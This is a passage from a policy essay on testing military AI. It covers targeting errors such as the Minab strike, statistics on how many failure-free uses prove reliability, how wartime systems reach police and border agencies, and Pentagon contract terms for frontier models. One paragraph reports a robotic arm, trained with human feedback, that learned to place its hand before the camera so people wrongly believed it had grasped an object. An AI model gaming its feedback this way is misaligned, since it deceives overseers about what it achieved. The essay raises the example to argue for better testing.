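
If commanders bypass the warnings and no specialist looks at the list, only the officer's check remains, and 50 × 0.2 = 10 old records get through. If the officer also becomes less careful, believing that Maven checks for old records, and catches only 20% of them, 50 × 0.8 = 40 get through. Maven's software is identical in all three cases, so a test of the software alone would give the same score in each. Even the first result is optimistic, because checks that rely on the same outdated database tend to miss the same sites.

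The Pentagon could run such a test by mixing records of sites that have become schools or clinics into a list of real military targets, then giving the list to ordinary targeting staff with a wartime deadline. Testers would count how many of the planted sites the staff approved and how many real targets they wrongly rejected. They could repeat the test at 100 and 1,000 targets a day to find the pace at which staff can no longer check targets reliably. A second team would do the same job without Maven, providing a comparison that the system's supporters and critics both lack.

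Workflow tests take up experienced staff, who are scarce in wartime, and people may be more careful when they suspect an exercise. The results also go out of date when the software or the team changes. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law. If applied strictly, that rule could also block a tool that flags old records, even though the manual process it would improve has never had to pass the same test. It seems more reasonable to require that people make fewer serious mistakes with the new system than without it when working at the pace commanders intend.

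The Pentagon defends AI targeting by emphasising precision and human judgment. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped "our leaders" to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Minab strike could have involved both precision and human judgment and still destroyed the school. The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen, and commanders had approved the attack. Accurate guidance made the mistake more deadly, and human approval was no protection when the people approving the target had the wrong information or ignored a warning about it.

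Speed has military value because a side that understands the battlefield first can strike before its enemy moves. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. In July Cooper reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces in November. This suggests that commanders should separate targets that would escape during a longer check from those that would still be there the next morning, though it doesn't show that the first day could safely have been slower.

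### Fewer people to check targets

The Pentagon created a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022, after the Kabul strike and a New York Times investigation of American air strikes. The plan had 133 actions, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog. Congress also directed the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The centre's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine at the end of that year.

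Hegseth made the cuts to civilian protection even though top commanders had unanimously objected when the Pentagon polled them, according to a ProPublica reporter who had seen the poll and was interviewed in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). The inspector general also found that defence leaders "withheld access" to tools that track the plan's progress, ProPublica reported.

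The centre's work included updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who led a branch there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work. A current list gives planners a second source to check against old entries in the targeting database. If the school had been on it, the discrepancy could have prompted someone to look again.

The error predated the cuts. The analyst's notes were from 2019, before the centre existed, and Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. A full staff might still have missed Minab, but the cuts made it less likely that anyone would catch the error.

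Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the school before the launch, according to Torpey. If each review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Working 12-hour shifts, ten people could finish in just over four days and one person in about six weeks. Software could shorten the list by picking out the sites with the oldest records, but a person would still have to review them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

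## Can use in combat take the place of testing?

Some officials and engineers think war is the best test of a weapon, so they see little point in longer tests at home. They are largely right about whether a drone can get through jamming and hit something, but combat is much worse at showing whether it hit the right thing, because often nobody finds out.

### The case for combat testing

Oleksiy Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told the Financial Times in 2023 that "you can't invent a better testing ground", Business Insider reported. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then minister of strategic industries, went further, telling Time magazine that Ukraine had no time to try its long-range drones on a range and was testing them in combat, according to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency.

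Kateryna Bondar makes the argument most fully in CSIS's *Closing the Loop*. American drones with autonomous features had recently gone through testing in the United States, but Ukrainian forces quickly lost them over the forests of Kharkiv. The vision software struggled to pick out objects in the dense foliage, and GPS jamming made navigation harder still. Testers also can't include tricks that the enemy hasn't invented yet, and Ukrainian operators told CSIS that each side often finds a way to trick the other's algorithms in less than a week. Putting tyres on top of a tank can be enough.

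Safety rules also keep test ranges from resembling war. Most American ranges do not allow active jamming, which could disrupt GPS, radio and commercial flights, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Military Seeks Ukraine-Like Conditions to Test Drones*. White Sands, the most capable range, has few free slots. Albon's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, wants to give companies better access to realistic test space.

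Engineers get feedback faster at the front. Many Ukrainian units have workshops there, some in the trenches, where engineers watch a drone fly and change its software on the spot. Oleksiy Babenko, who founded the manufacturer Vyriy Drone, told CSIS that working this closely with soldiers can raise accuracy from 10% to 70–80% in a single upgrade cycle. He sells drones and didn't say how many flights the figures came from, but it is easy to believe that accuracy improves.

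War also produces data that no test range could supply. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI on 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of Ukrainian drone footage, according to Hale (2026) in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

Combat testing can expose capabilities to adversaries, a military disadvantage that its supporters mention less often. Jack Watling, an analyst at RUSI, pointed out in its *Military briefing* (2023) that the West had exposed many of its capabilities to Russia and China in Ukraine, and would have to change how some equipment works.

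Bondar wants American drones to go through short trials in Ukraine under battlefield-like conditions first. Only the best would then spend one to three months with front-line units. Ukraine has built test sites for such trials, including one with hills and artillery craters. Her evidence is a good argument for making combat the last stage of testing, but it gives much less support to Kamyshin's position that combat can be the only stage.

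### How many clean uses are enough?

Ukraine's trial required two hits in three attempts, so the seven companies together made at most 21 attempts. The attackers in Iran hit 13,000 targets in about a month. This difference in scale matters because a short run of successes proves very little.

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

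(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An army needs about 3,000 uses without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the system fails once, the army needs about 4,700 uses in total.

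Drug-safety researchers use the same formula, which they call the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero.

Range tests often fall far short of these numbers. Lockheed Martin advertised a "100% success rate" for its THAAD missile-defence system, which hit 12 out of 12 targets in flight tests between 2007 and 2015, according to POGO, a group that investigates government waste. For 12 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate. POGO adds that the system has struggled in actual combat, which lends some support to Bondar's argument.

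Combat could supply the thousands of trials that testing lacks, but the sample size, n, includes only the uses whose outcome somebody has checked. If an army launches 3,000 drones and checks what happened to 100 of them, n is 100.

### Updates and new fronts

The formula also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that their reliability estimates for self-driving cars hold only between significant software updates or changes of environment, unless the assessor uses a model that accounts for the change.

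This makes it hard to improve a system rapidly and also prove that it is safe. If a military unit switched to a new language model every three months, it would need about 33 checked and faultless uses a day to reach 3,000 by the time the next model arrived. Drones also become outdated quickly. Participants at a conference described by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, said that drones that had worked three months earlier might no longer be relevant.

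Old evidence can still be useful after an update. If engineers change only the radio, thousands of earlier flights are still good evidence about the vision software. But the vision software can lose an ability when it is retrained. Running the new version on a fixed set of recorded battlefield scenes would catch some of these losses within hours, without endangering anyone.

Moving a drone to another part of the front can matter as much as updating its software. In a hypothetical example, a drone's software makes 3,000 strikes without hitting a civilian vehicle, 2,900 of them over empty fields and 100 in a town where people still live. The upper limit for all the strikes together is 0.1%, but for the town it is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. If the army then advances into more towns, it needs the town figure. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on self-driving systems, recommends estimating reliability separately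 for each kind of situation, partly because nobody can drive enough miles to prove that catastrophic failures are rare.

Strikes may also happen under the same conditions. A thousand attacks on the same road in one clear week are not a thousand independent trials. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who suspects this kind of dependence. As trials without failure accumulate, the confidence the assessor can justify in the worst case first rises, then falls. A very long run without failure could mean the software is reliable, but it could also mean conditions have been easy for a long time.

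### When nobody knows who was hit

Missing facts can distort an error rate more than a small sample can. In another example with invented numbers, an army carries out 1,000 strikes and later confirms the victim's identity in 200. It finds four errors among those 200, so the error rate for confirmed cases is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%.

The other 800 strikes could all have been correct, or they could all have been wrong:

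lowest possible rate = 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4%

highest possible rate = (4 + 800) ÷ 1,000 = 80.4%

There is no good reason to settle on 2%, although nobody would seriously expect 80.4%. The 200 confirmed cases could easily be the ones with the fewest errors, because an army can identify a well-known commander more easily than a stranger in a ruined house and is also less likely to have mistaken the commander for someone else.

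More strikes would not narrow the range, because its width depends on the share of strikes that nobody resolved. With 10,000 strikes, 2,000 confirmed identities and 40 errors, the range would still be 0.4% to 80.4%. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, burglaries are probably rare, but if only 10% reply, the same answer is much weaker evidence.

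A small random check would help a great deal. Suppose investigators pick 100 of the 800 unresolved strikes at random, identify the victims in all of them, and find ten errors. The best estimate is then 80 errors among the 800, which makes 84 in total, or 8.4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 15%. A hundred investigations would have cut an 80-point range to about 11 points and shown that the original 2% was too low.

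The check works only if investigators can reach the site or find other evidence of who was there. In Gaza, the army reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants, so it had no way to narrow the range.

### Faults that combat reveals and faults it hides

Combat quickly reveals faults that hinder the people using a weapon, such as missed targets and lost video links. But somebody still has to believe their complaints, and the U.S. Navy at first dismissed those of the crews who fired the Mark 14 torpedo.

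The Patriot's later history shows how a weapon can do well where its faults are visible and badly where they are not. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, said the United States spent more than $3 billion improving the system's ground equipment after the Gulf War of 1991 (quoted in The Register, 2004). In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight successes and one probable success.

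Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or about 20,500 for each shootdown. At that rate, an equally large air campaign would have about a 14% chance of having no such shootdowns. Its commanders might then have cited 41,000 sorties without a shootdown as proof that the Patriot could recognise friendly aircraft.

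One of the causes was already known from training. The radio system that aircraft use to identify themselves had performed very poorly in many exercises, though nobody was killed in them. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had made a lasting repair.

Another cause was how people worked with the software. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust it. That made sense for defence against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Over-trust is hard to see in a combat record because careful and careless operators get the same results as long as the software is right. Testers can tell them apart by deliberately giving operators wrong proposals, but no commander would do that during a real attack.

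A system that has learned the wrong goal can also appear to succeed. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people watching think it had grasped the object. A target detector could make a similar mistake. If only military vehicles drive near the trenches, software that has learned to attack any vehicle near a trench will score as well as software that recognises tanks. The difference would appear when an ambulance drove near a trench and the faulty software attacked it. A better camera or a faster drone would only make that software more dangerous.

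Large data sets do not automatically solve this. Video from a strike shows what the target looked like from above, but may not show who was inside. If developers label every destroyed vehicle as a correct target and retrain on that footage, they teach the software to repeat its mistakes.

Test ranges are unrealistic, but the testers know what every target is because they put it there. In combat the conditions are real, but the army doesn't know what every target is, so neither can replace the other.

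### What would make field use count as evidence

Civilian safety standards let a product's history in service count as evidence, a method engineers call "proven in use", but the conditions are strict. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that, for the most critical functions, one European standard recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience, and detailed records of even minor changes. An attack drone that flies for 15 minutes would need four million flights to reach a million hours, so that figure would make little sense for it. Requiring detailed records is much more reasonable.

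Kreps wants every AI recommendation to be recorded with the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence. Logs should also include the targets that the software passed over, since nobody can calculate from a list of attacks how many it missed. They should also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that recording both only as "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In one of their worst-case calculations, an assessor who distinguished the two needed about a thousand times as many failure-free trials to regain confidence after a single failure as one who did not.

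People outside the unit then have to check a random sample of strikes, including who was hit. The Gulf War shows how unreliable a success rate can be when an army works it out afterwards from whatever data it has. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf once gave the Patriot's record against Scuds as 33 out of 33, and that President George H. W. Bush gave it as 41 out of 42. The Army later reduced its claims to 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of success in about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16%. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were also overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

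Staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. An army could first use 50 drones on a stretch of front where no civilians remain, and expand to harder places only after independent reviewers have checked the results. Each stage has to resemble the next in some respects, or the early results will be of little use.

Commanders should also decide in advance what would make them stop using the system. Suppose a unit will pause if it finds three wrong targets in its first 200 checked strikes. If the true error rate is 3%, the unit will pause 94% of the time, and if the rate is only 0.5%, it will pause unnecessarily 8% of the time. Officers may disagree about whether three is the right number, but they should settle it before the first strike. Otherwise they may explain away each error as it comes, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings.

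The last requirement is a comparison group. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in the air or landed as duds, so wreckage alone couldn't prove an interception. CSIS recommends "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI, to separate the tool's effect from everything else. New equipment is usually scarce at first, so some units have to wait for it anyway. Sharing it out by lottery would be fair, and would create a comparison group without withholding a useful weapon for the sake of an experiment.

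Medicine shows that safety can be studied during use, even under pressure. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* examined a painkiller's safety in emergency care after regulators had authorised it. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the upper limit for liver problems at 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But they expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a similar number of patients who received other treatment. Without this comparison group, they could not have known whether 16 cases was a warning sign or normal. Mistaken strikes also happen without AI, so a count of them needs the same kind of comparison.

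### Who does this now?

No armed force is known to meet all of these conditions, but some practices come close to meeting some of them. *Not All Mid-Range Drones, Ukraine’s New Ace, Arrive War-Ready* (2026) describes a staged release run by a Ukrainian pilot, known as Spring, who checks new strike drones for her unit and has a strong interest in whether they work. She flies each type at a test range, then runs more trials at the front, and only then approves it for combat crews. She also tries to keep out products from manufacturers that don't take responsibility for faults.

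The Pentagon's manual on AI tests requires programme managers to have a process to detect and track changes in performance after fielding. Courtney, a Navy officer, notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the monthly reports required by the January 2026 strategy focus on new capabilities instead. He proposes automatic monitoring of fielded systems and quarterly joint test reviews for the strategy's main projects.

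Vernon's *Fighting for Survival* explains that Ukrainian units earn points for video-confirmed kills and spend them on drones. This gives soldiers a good reason to record their successes but no obvious reason to submit footage of a miss or a burning civilian car. If the government also awarded points for complete recordings of randomly chosen missions, whatever they showed, it could calculate how often drones fail as well as how often they kill.

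## How do systems built in war reach police, borders and civilian markets?

A combat record helps sell a system to police forces and border agencies, which then use it on different people and for different purposes. Four things can spread from a war to civilian life: the product itself, data from combat, the people and companies involved, and permission to skip tests. Each can spread without the others. For example, an engineer can move from an army drone project to a company that makes airport sensors, even if the wartime exemption from testing doesn't apply there.

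Three questions show how worrying a particular case is:

- Is the civilian system the same one that the armed forces used?
- Did anyone test it again for its new job?
- Did an exemption from testing come with it?

The worst combination of answers would be yes, no and yes, and the first American border drones came close to it. In other cases, civilian agencies mostly avoided tests by using their own exemptions.

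### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photos from social networks and other websites to build a search engine for faces. A user uploads a photo and gets back possible matches. Ukraine's defence ministry began using it free of charge in March 2022, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine has started using Clearview AI’s facial recognition during war* (2022). The company had offered to help uncover Russian attackers and identify the dead, and an adviser suggested using it to check people at checkpoints.

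American agencies were using the product before it was offered to Ukraine. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a February 2020 report that its users included the Justice Department and two immigration agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). At least 600 law-enforcement agencies had used it by April 2022, according to The Japan Times (2022). The newspaper also suggested that the offer to Ukraine was good publicity for the company, which several countries had banned.

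US agencies have bought more since then. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* reports that ICE spent nearly $4 million, partly to investigate people it believed had assaulted officers. CBP placed two small orders for border patrol sectors in June 2025, then paid $225,000 in February 2026 for 15 licences at its intelligence and targeting units. There is no public evidence that Ukraine's experience persuaded either agency to buy.

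The product has also changed. Clearview's database held about 10 billion photos when Ukraine began using it and now holds more than 60 billion, which affects its accuracy:

expected false matches = photos searched × false-match rate

Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every billion photos of strangers. A search of 10 billion photos would produce about 10 false matches, and a search of 60 billion about 60. Clearview could require a closer resemblance, but the software would then miss more of the people it should find. The US standards agency, NIST, tested Clearview's algorithm in 2021 with good results, but on a database of millions of photos, not billions.

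CBP's contract requires Clearview to pass an independent assessment of its security and privacy controls before it handles sensitive information, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. The contract also refers to a future decision on whether the tool needs a full privacy assessment. Biometric Update found no published assessment specific to Clearview, though CBP may have done one privately. The Interior Department, which polices some tribal lands, wrote its own, the *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). But a privacy review mainly examines how an agency handles personal data, so a tool that often returns the wrong person could still pass.

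The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE and CBP, loosened its own testing rules; Ukraine's wartime exemptions did not cover any American agency. In February 2025 the department removed from its website a 2023 directive that had called for testing face recognition for unintended bias. Staff at a federal privacy board noticed the deletion, and the department did not clarify the directive's status, Biometric Update reports. The department also heavily uses a process for exempting AI tools that federal guidance presumes to be "high-impact", according to FedScoop. FedScoop adds that small, short pilot projects are also exempt from the minimum risk practices, although agencies should still apply them where practicable.

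### Drones on the American border

Military use of similar drones helped to justify letting US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) skip a civilian check. CBP has flown the Predator B, an unarmed relative of the military's Reaper drone, since 2005. Earlier Predators had flown in combat for years, but mostly in skies with few airliners. To fly over the United States, CBP needed permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which normally required the operator to certify that a drone was airworthy. CBP could not do so. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported that the FAA temporarily waived the requirement because of national security and past experience with similar drones.

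On 25 April 2006, one of these drones crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had locked up, as the consoles had before, so the pilot switched control to a second console that a colleague was using for the camera. The same lever adjusted the camera in one mode and controlled the engine's fuel in the other. The pilot did not match the lever positions before switching, so the switch cut off the fuel. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

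Rehearsing a few console failures with ordinary crews could have exposed this danger. Thousands of combat hours would be weaker evidence, because an air force can accept occasionally losing an uncrewed aircraft over enemy territory more easily than a border agency can accept losing one over a town. The investigators issued 22 safety recommendations. CBP still needed FAA permission, which sets conditions on where and how its drones fly.

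A drone can get permission to fly without evidence that it is useful. In 2015 the Homeland Security inspector general estimated that CBP's drones cost $12,255 per flight hour and found that the agency had no performance measures for them. After about nine years of flights, CBP could not show how much they had improved border security. Even a simple comparison of similar stretches of border with and without drones would have helped.

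In February 2026 the FAA, the US air-safety regulator, briefly closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas. Officials told American news organisations that border officers had used an anti-drone laser, on loan from the Pentagon, before the FAA had finished assessing the danger to aircraft. If that is right, a military weapon reached civilian airspace before its safety check was complete, but the FAA could still keep airliners away from it.

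### From targeting software to immigration enforcement

Palantir, which built the current version of the Maven targeting system, was selling software to American intelligence analysts years before Maven existed. The software links records of people, phones, vehicles and places across separate databases. ICE has used Palantir products in its investigations since the early 2010s, and in April 2025 it awarded the company $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS. That September, Palantir signed a partnership with Britain's defence ministry. The UK government says one aim of the partnership is to improve targeting.

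The military and ICE share a supplier, its engineers and a method of combining records, but no public evidence shows that ICE received the parts of Maven that rank targets or match them with weapons. Critics who call ImmigrationOS a battlefield system are therefore claiming more than the evidence supports.

Still, similar methods can have similar faults. An outdated record put the school in Minab on a target list. ICE also uses a Palantir tool called ELITE that scores how likely a person is to be at a given address, so an outdated address could realistically send immigration officers to a family that has just moved in. A tester could measure this risk by running ELITE on several hundred people whose current addresses are known, including many who moved recently, but no results from such a test are public.

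The Pentagon's test waivers do not apply to ICE, and Homeland Security has published privacy assessments of earlier Palantir systems at the agency. Homeland Security's own exemptions are a more likely way for ICE to avoid testing. Military experience could also improve the civilian software. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck old intelligence, and a similar check on old addresses would help immigration officers and the people who live at those addresses now.

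### Ukraine's battlefield data

In March 2026 Ukraine's government created a legal way for companies and allied governments to train AI on combat footage. Ukraine wants partners to improve drone autonomy faster, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* explains. DW described the result as direct access to more than two million hours of drone footage. The legal terms are stricter than that, according to Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary from a Ukrainian law firm:

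- Companies may train and test models with the ministry's software, but they may not extract, copy or pass on the footage.
- Each company signs a non-exclusive agreement that sets the territory and length of use, confidentiality, monitoring and liability. Ukrainian companies do not pay for the right of use.
- Foreign defence authorities need a treaty or an access agreement. Russia may not take part, nor may states under certain EU arms restrictions or with serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering.
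- The ministry needs an export permit to send military goods abroad under the project.

The ministry also anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect soldiers, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

Avengers Labs, the main platform, holds 5 million labelled frames. They come from many flights, but at 25 frames a second they would make only about 56 hours of continuous video. The labels are the expensive part, and the ministry argues in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a private company could hardly build a comparable set.

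These terms protect Ukraine's secrets well. The ones in Asters's summary don't require a company to retest a model before using it for another purpose, though an individual agreement might. In an earlier version of this arrangement, developers trained their algorithms on government computers and then installed encrypted copies on drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Those copies would carry any mistakes the model had learned from the footage, even if the footage itself never left Ukraine.

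*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine announced a data agreement with Germany in April 2026 and one with Britain in August. Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, especially in machines that must work without communications or satellite navigation. Denmark signed a letter of intent in November, according to *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026).

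Few of the resulting products are public. The most advanced British one uses AI and buried fibre-optic cable to detect intruders. It will first protect a military site from "protestors and hostile actors", and could later guard airports, prisons, railways and energy plants, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. This is the clearest published plan to bring a product developed with battlefield data into civilian use.

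The cable sensor is a new British system, so a Ukrainian weapons approval would not cover it. The government says the sensor uses Ukrainian data but does not say what kind. Avengers Labs holds mainly images, whereas a cable like this usually senses vibration. Footsteps near a trench at night are probably a soldier's, but near a British railway they may be a dog walker's or a track worker's. The developers would therefore need to measure false alarms at each kind of site. No such results have been published, nor has any exemption from testing. A false alarm that sends a guard to look does little harm, so a short trial at an airport could be enough before wider use there.

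British officials are also considering using the data for decision support and to identify targets, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). Separately, British developers built a drone swarm with Ukrainian help. In a trial, the drones tracked a mock armoured column and waited for an operator's permission to attack, RBC-Ukraine reports.

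Inside Ukraine, more than 100 companies use another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which Palantir helped to create. Its images of aerial targets help companies build interceptor drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that one participant in Brave1 can automate 95% of the interception process. This figure does not measure how many interceptions succeed.

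### "Battle-tested" as a selling point

Armed forces have good reasons to prefer a weapon that has worked in war. According to Nordic Defence Sector, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has offered Denmark innovations that "have proven effective on the battlefield", and Denmark has agreed to work on removing obstacles to its forces buying Ukrainian equipment. Those obstacles could be paperwork or useful tests, and which kind Denmark removes matters more than how many.

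Makers of guidance systems also use combat experience to sell their products. Auterion, an American company that supplies guidance kits for Ukrainian drones, promoted its experience there when it signed an agreement with Taiwan's state weapons developer in 2025. Israel's defence ministry credited combat performance for the country's record arms exports of more than $14.7 billion in 2024. Missiles and air defence made up almost half of that total, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for AI in particular.

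Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone destroyed many Armenian vehicles in 2020 and then sold widely. It also did well in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine used it much less near the front once Russia had organised its air defences better. The TB2 was battle-tested, but a buyer would have needed to know which defences it had faced.

Ukraine now has a procedure that could make the label more informative. Since April 2026, the defence ministry has been able to buy new products for trials in combat. Asters explains that each trial ends with a report on whether the product met its declared characteristics and helped with a real military problem, and units can attach videos and log files. A foreign buyer could ask for that report, including the failures. The buyer would still need to run its own trials for a city police force, because a declared range or hit rate doesn't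 measure the risk to bystanders.

Criminal groups also learn from wars, and they don't need export permits to do so. Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from commercial drones for years, and Mexico's army acknowledged in 2024 that such attacks had killed soldiers. In July 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Ukrainian and Mexican security services were investigating whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly attack drones. The suspicion is unproven, but if it is right, trained people carried the technique home. The evidence on cartels mostly concerns ordinary drones, home-made bombs and pilots' skills, and does not show that cartels widely use military guidance modules.

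### Civilian technology goes to war first

Much of the technology was in civilian use first. Ukraine's defence ministry doubled its orders of commercial Mavic, Autel and Matrice drones, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. Breaking Defense reports that most of the algorithms in Ukraine's early guided drones came from free, publicly available models, which developers retrained on classified footage. American police used Clearview before a Ukrainian ministry did.

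Armed forces used these products in conditions that their makers had not tested. For example, a camera drone that is safe for filming a wedding has not been tested with a grenade attached. If a modified version later returns to a civilian market, the original drone's safety record is also poor evidence that the modified one is safe.

Civilian authorities can require new checks when a wartime system enters civilian use, but they have done so unevenly. The FAA waived proof of airworthiness for the first border drones but kept control over where they flew. Regulators in France and Canada acted against Clearview for collecting people's photos without consent, not for failing an accuracy test. The EU's AI Act can cover a military system that police adopt. The United States has no equivalent of the FAA for police software, so police across the country can use a face-recognition tool whose accuracy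 no federal regulator has approved.

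## Do wartime rules change how frontier AI developers test and release models?

Military demand has clearly changed the terms on which American AI companies sell models to the armed forces. There is much less evidence that it has changed how long they test those models before release. The companies mostly design these tests themselves, so they can shorten them without a waiver, and at least one did so while its Pentagon business was still small.

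### How developers opened their models to the military

In January 2024, OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models, but it still barred customers from using the models to develop weapons or hurt people. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency.

Meta's licence for its Llama models also banned military use. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

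All three companies changed their policies before Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, so the memo can't have been the cause. They were more likely attracted by defence work in general. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Most of these companies have since gone further. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models in any lawful situation. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements to put models from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others on its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies, and DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight. There is no public sign that Meta has withdrawn its exception, and agencies that downloaded Llama would keep their copies even if it did.

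### "Any lawful use"

Two demands in Hegseth's January 2026 memo directly affect developers. He wanted the military to be using the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and directed the Department of War to use only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

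A usage policy is partly a safety document. Anthropic's covers, among other things, "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Under an "any lawful use" contract, a developer can still warn the Pentagon that a model is unreliable for some job, but it can't forbid using the model for that job. The law will seldom determine whether the model is reliable enough, because it sets no maximum error rate for a language model that ranks targets, so a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it.

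### What 30 days leaves time to test

The 30 days start when a model goes on public sale. A developer that spent two extra months on its own tests would release the model later but could still meet the target. The target mainly puts time pressure on the checks done after release.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the checks a new Claude model goes through before the Pentagon approves it. Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations.

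Thirty days contain about 21 working days. Suppose that installing the model and checking its security take ten of them, and that five experts then judge its answers for eight hours a day, at ten minutes each. They can judge

11 days × 5 experts × 8 hours × 6 answers an hour = 2,640 answers

If the experts find no serious error in 2,640 answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3 ÷ 2,640, or about 0.11%, which is good evidence for one narrow job. If they divide their time equally among six jobs, they check 440 answers for each, and the limit rises to about 0.7%. That would be low enough for a tool that drafts emails, but a tool that proposes 1,000 targets a day could still make about seven serious errors a day.

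This schedule leaves no time to test the model with ordinary users under wartime pressure, or to fix the problems that experts find. The board that Hegseth created in the same memo could waive a test required by policy if it doesn't fit the schedule. Giving testers the model before its public release would be a much safer way to gain time, and the memo does not prevent this.

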